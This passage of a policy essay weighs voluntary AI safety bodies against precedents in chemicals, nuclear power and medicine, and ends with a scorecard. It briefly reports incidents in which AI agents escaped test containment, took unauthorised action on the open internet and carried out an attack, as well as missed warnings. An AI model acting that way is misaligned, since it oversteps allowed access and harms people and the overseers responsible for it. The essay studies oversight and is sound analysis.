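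The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement covers capabilities of concern, which the Forum says include model autonomy, so a warning about agents escaping from a test would have been within its scope. Neither OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July nor Anthropic's of 30 July mentions the Forum. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives were publicly demanding more details from OpenAI, which suggests that at least some of the industry had not received them privately.

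Members may still have exchanged confidential messages through the channel, and the executives may have wanted the public to have the details too. The Forum could settle whether members used the channel by publishing the date of the first message about each incident.

A company cannot warn others about something it has not yet understood, however good the channel for sharing warnings. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack only a day before disclosing it publicly, so a private warning about the attack could have reached rivals at most one day earlier. A warning based on the alert of 27 June could have come 24 days before the public disclosure, but OpenAI's staff had judged that alert too minor to stop a test. An early-warning agreement should therefore require members to report any unauthorised internet access during a test before anyone decides how serious it is.

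Outside experts improved the assessment afterwards. METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit that studies AI safety, received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work and used them to correct the first account of the agents' motives. But Forlini reports that OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7–13 July, which excludes the missed warnings of May and June. The review therefore covers why the agents attacked in much more depth than why the company failed to stop them. A body that commissions such a review should choose the period itself.

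### Counting incidents fairly

Anthropic's fourth case shows that the number of known cases can rise without any increase in danger. The company first searched about 141,000 test transcripts and missed this case. It later widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no others, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The total rose from three to four because Anthropic looked harder, and the fourth case was older than the other three.

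Incident rates are also easy to misread. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that agents took unauthorised action on the open internet in 10 of its 122 cybersecurity evaluations, or 8%. Anthropic's first three incidents involved six of 141,006 runs, or about 0.004%. These rates can't be compared directly, because an evaluation may contain many runs and the tests differed in their tasks and internet access. Before a body compares companies, it should define a test and an incident and set how thoroughly each company must search for incidents. Otherwise, a company could look safer because it searched less.

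### Chemicals: promises without outside checks

AI has too short a record to show whether participation reduces harm over many years, but older industries offer some evidence. The US chemical industry adopted the Responsible Care programme in 1988, after a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members promised to cut pollution and improve safety, and for more than a decade the programme did not require outside certification.

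The economists Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) studied 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. After adjusting for the possibility that dirtier firms were more likely to join, they found that members' plants released 15.9% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants of non-members. Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) had found that members improved more slowly than non-members.

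In a separate study of nearly 3,000 plants, however, the same two economists estimated that membership reduced the likelihood of accidents by about 69%. A plausible reason for the difference is that an explosion injures a company's own workers and destroys its equipment, whereas pollution mostly harms neighbours. If AI companies respond in the same way, a voluntary forum will do more about model theft than about discrimination or manipulation, whose victims are outsiders.

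The industry made outside certification compulsory for members in the mid-2000s. The effect of that change is less well established. Simply comparing pollution before and after would not isolate it, because regulations, products and the mix of plants also changed. The earlier results are a strong warning about unchecked promises, but they do not show how much certification would help.

Researchers could do these studies only because US law had required plants to report their toxic releases to a public register since the late 1980s, whether or not they joined. AI has no equivalent, so if only participants report incidents, nobody can compare them with non-participants.

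### Nuclear power: peer review with a regulator behind it

US nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island. Teams that include staff from other operators inspect and grade each plant about every two years. The grades are confidential, but chief executives learn how their plants compare with others, and the industry's mutual insurer considers the grades when setting premiums.

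INPO's head, James Ellis, told the US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010 that automatic shutdowns at a typical plant had fallen from seven a year in the early 1980s to none. This is a large improvement, but every operator belonged to INPO, so there is no comparison group. Over the same period, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its rules, operators gained experience, and idle plants became more expensive. INPO probably contributed, but nobody can say how much.

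The political scientist Joseph Rees, who studied INPO, argued that its influence depended on the regulator's power in the background. The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania is one case that suggests this. INPO had criticised the plant for years, but this peer pressure had little success. In March 1987 the regulator shut the plant after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a scathing assessment, and the company's top executives left.

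Some of these conditions hold for AI. There are few leading developers, they understand one another's technology, and one company's failure can damage them all, as the reaction to the July attack showed. But AI developers compete for customers much more directly than nuclear operators did in the 1980s, so they have more reason to hide weaknesses from their peers. AI developers in the United States also don't need a licence to operate, so no regulator can withdraw one. The EU comes closer to having that power, because the Commission can restrict a model on the EU market.

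### Medicine: who sponsors the test

Medical research provides the best numbers on how a company's interest can affect published evidence. In a Cochrane review, a type of systematic review with strict published methods, Andreas Lundh and colleagues (2017) combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Industry-sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report that the product worked, based on 2,923 studies. At that rate, if 50 of 100 other studies reported that a drug worked, about 64 of 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 34% more likely to reach a conclusion that favoured the sponsor, based on 4,583 studies.

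Part of this gap may be innocent, because companies may choose to test the products they expect to succeed. Standard checks for bias in a study's methods did not explain the gap, but a sponsor can run a competent trial and still get a flattering result, for instance by comparing its drug with too low a dose of a competitor's.

A developer that tests its own model has the same freedom, and a panel that checks only whether the reported test was well run would miss the effects of that freedom. Medicine partly addresses this problem by registering trials in advance, and AI could do the same. A developer could tell the AI Office which tests it will run and what results would worry it before it sees any results. It would need freedom to add tests as it learned more about the model, but it would have to explain why it dropped any.

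### A short scorecard

An organiser can turn the chain into four questions and add a fifth about independence. In the table, 0 means no public evidence, 1 means only the body or its participants claim an effect, and 2 means outsiders can check it. The scores are based on what was public in early December 2026.

| Question | Frontier Model Forum | EU Scientific Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Does it receive evidence from companies that is not public? | 1: it reports that members share vulnerabilities and jailbreaks | 0: the Commission has not announced whether the panel will read companies' replies |
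| Has that evidence changed an assessment? | 1: it says that shared information informed its guidance and test data | 0: it has announced no alert |
| Has a developer changed a safeguard as a result? | 1: it claims improvements but names no case | 0: nobody has announced one |
| Does it track harm with a consistent method? | 0 | 0 |
| Can it act on a finding that companies dislike? | 0: company representatives make up its board | 2: EU law lets a majority of members send the AI Office a formal warning |

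The total scores, three for the Forum and two for the panel, are misleading. The Forum's points all rest on its own claims, and it has had more than three years to produce evidence, while the panel has had about six months. The panel's two points are for a power it has not used. An organiser should look at where each body scored zero, because a body with good evidence but no independence needs a different remedy from one that is independent but lacks good evidence.

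The Forum and the Commission could both improve their scores with little effort. The Forum could publish, with the companies' consent, one dated case in which a member's warning led another member to repair a safeguard. The Commission could let the panel's experts read the replies about containment breaches and ask them to record their risk estimates before and after reading.
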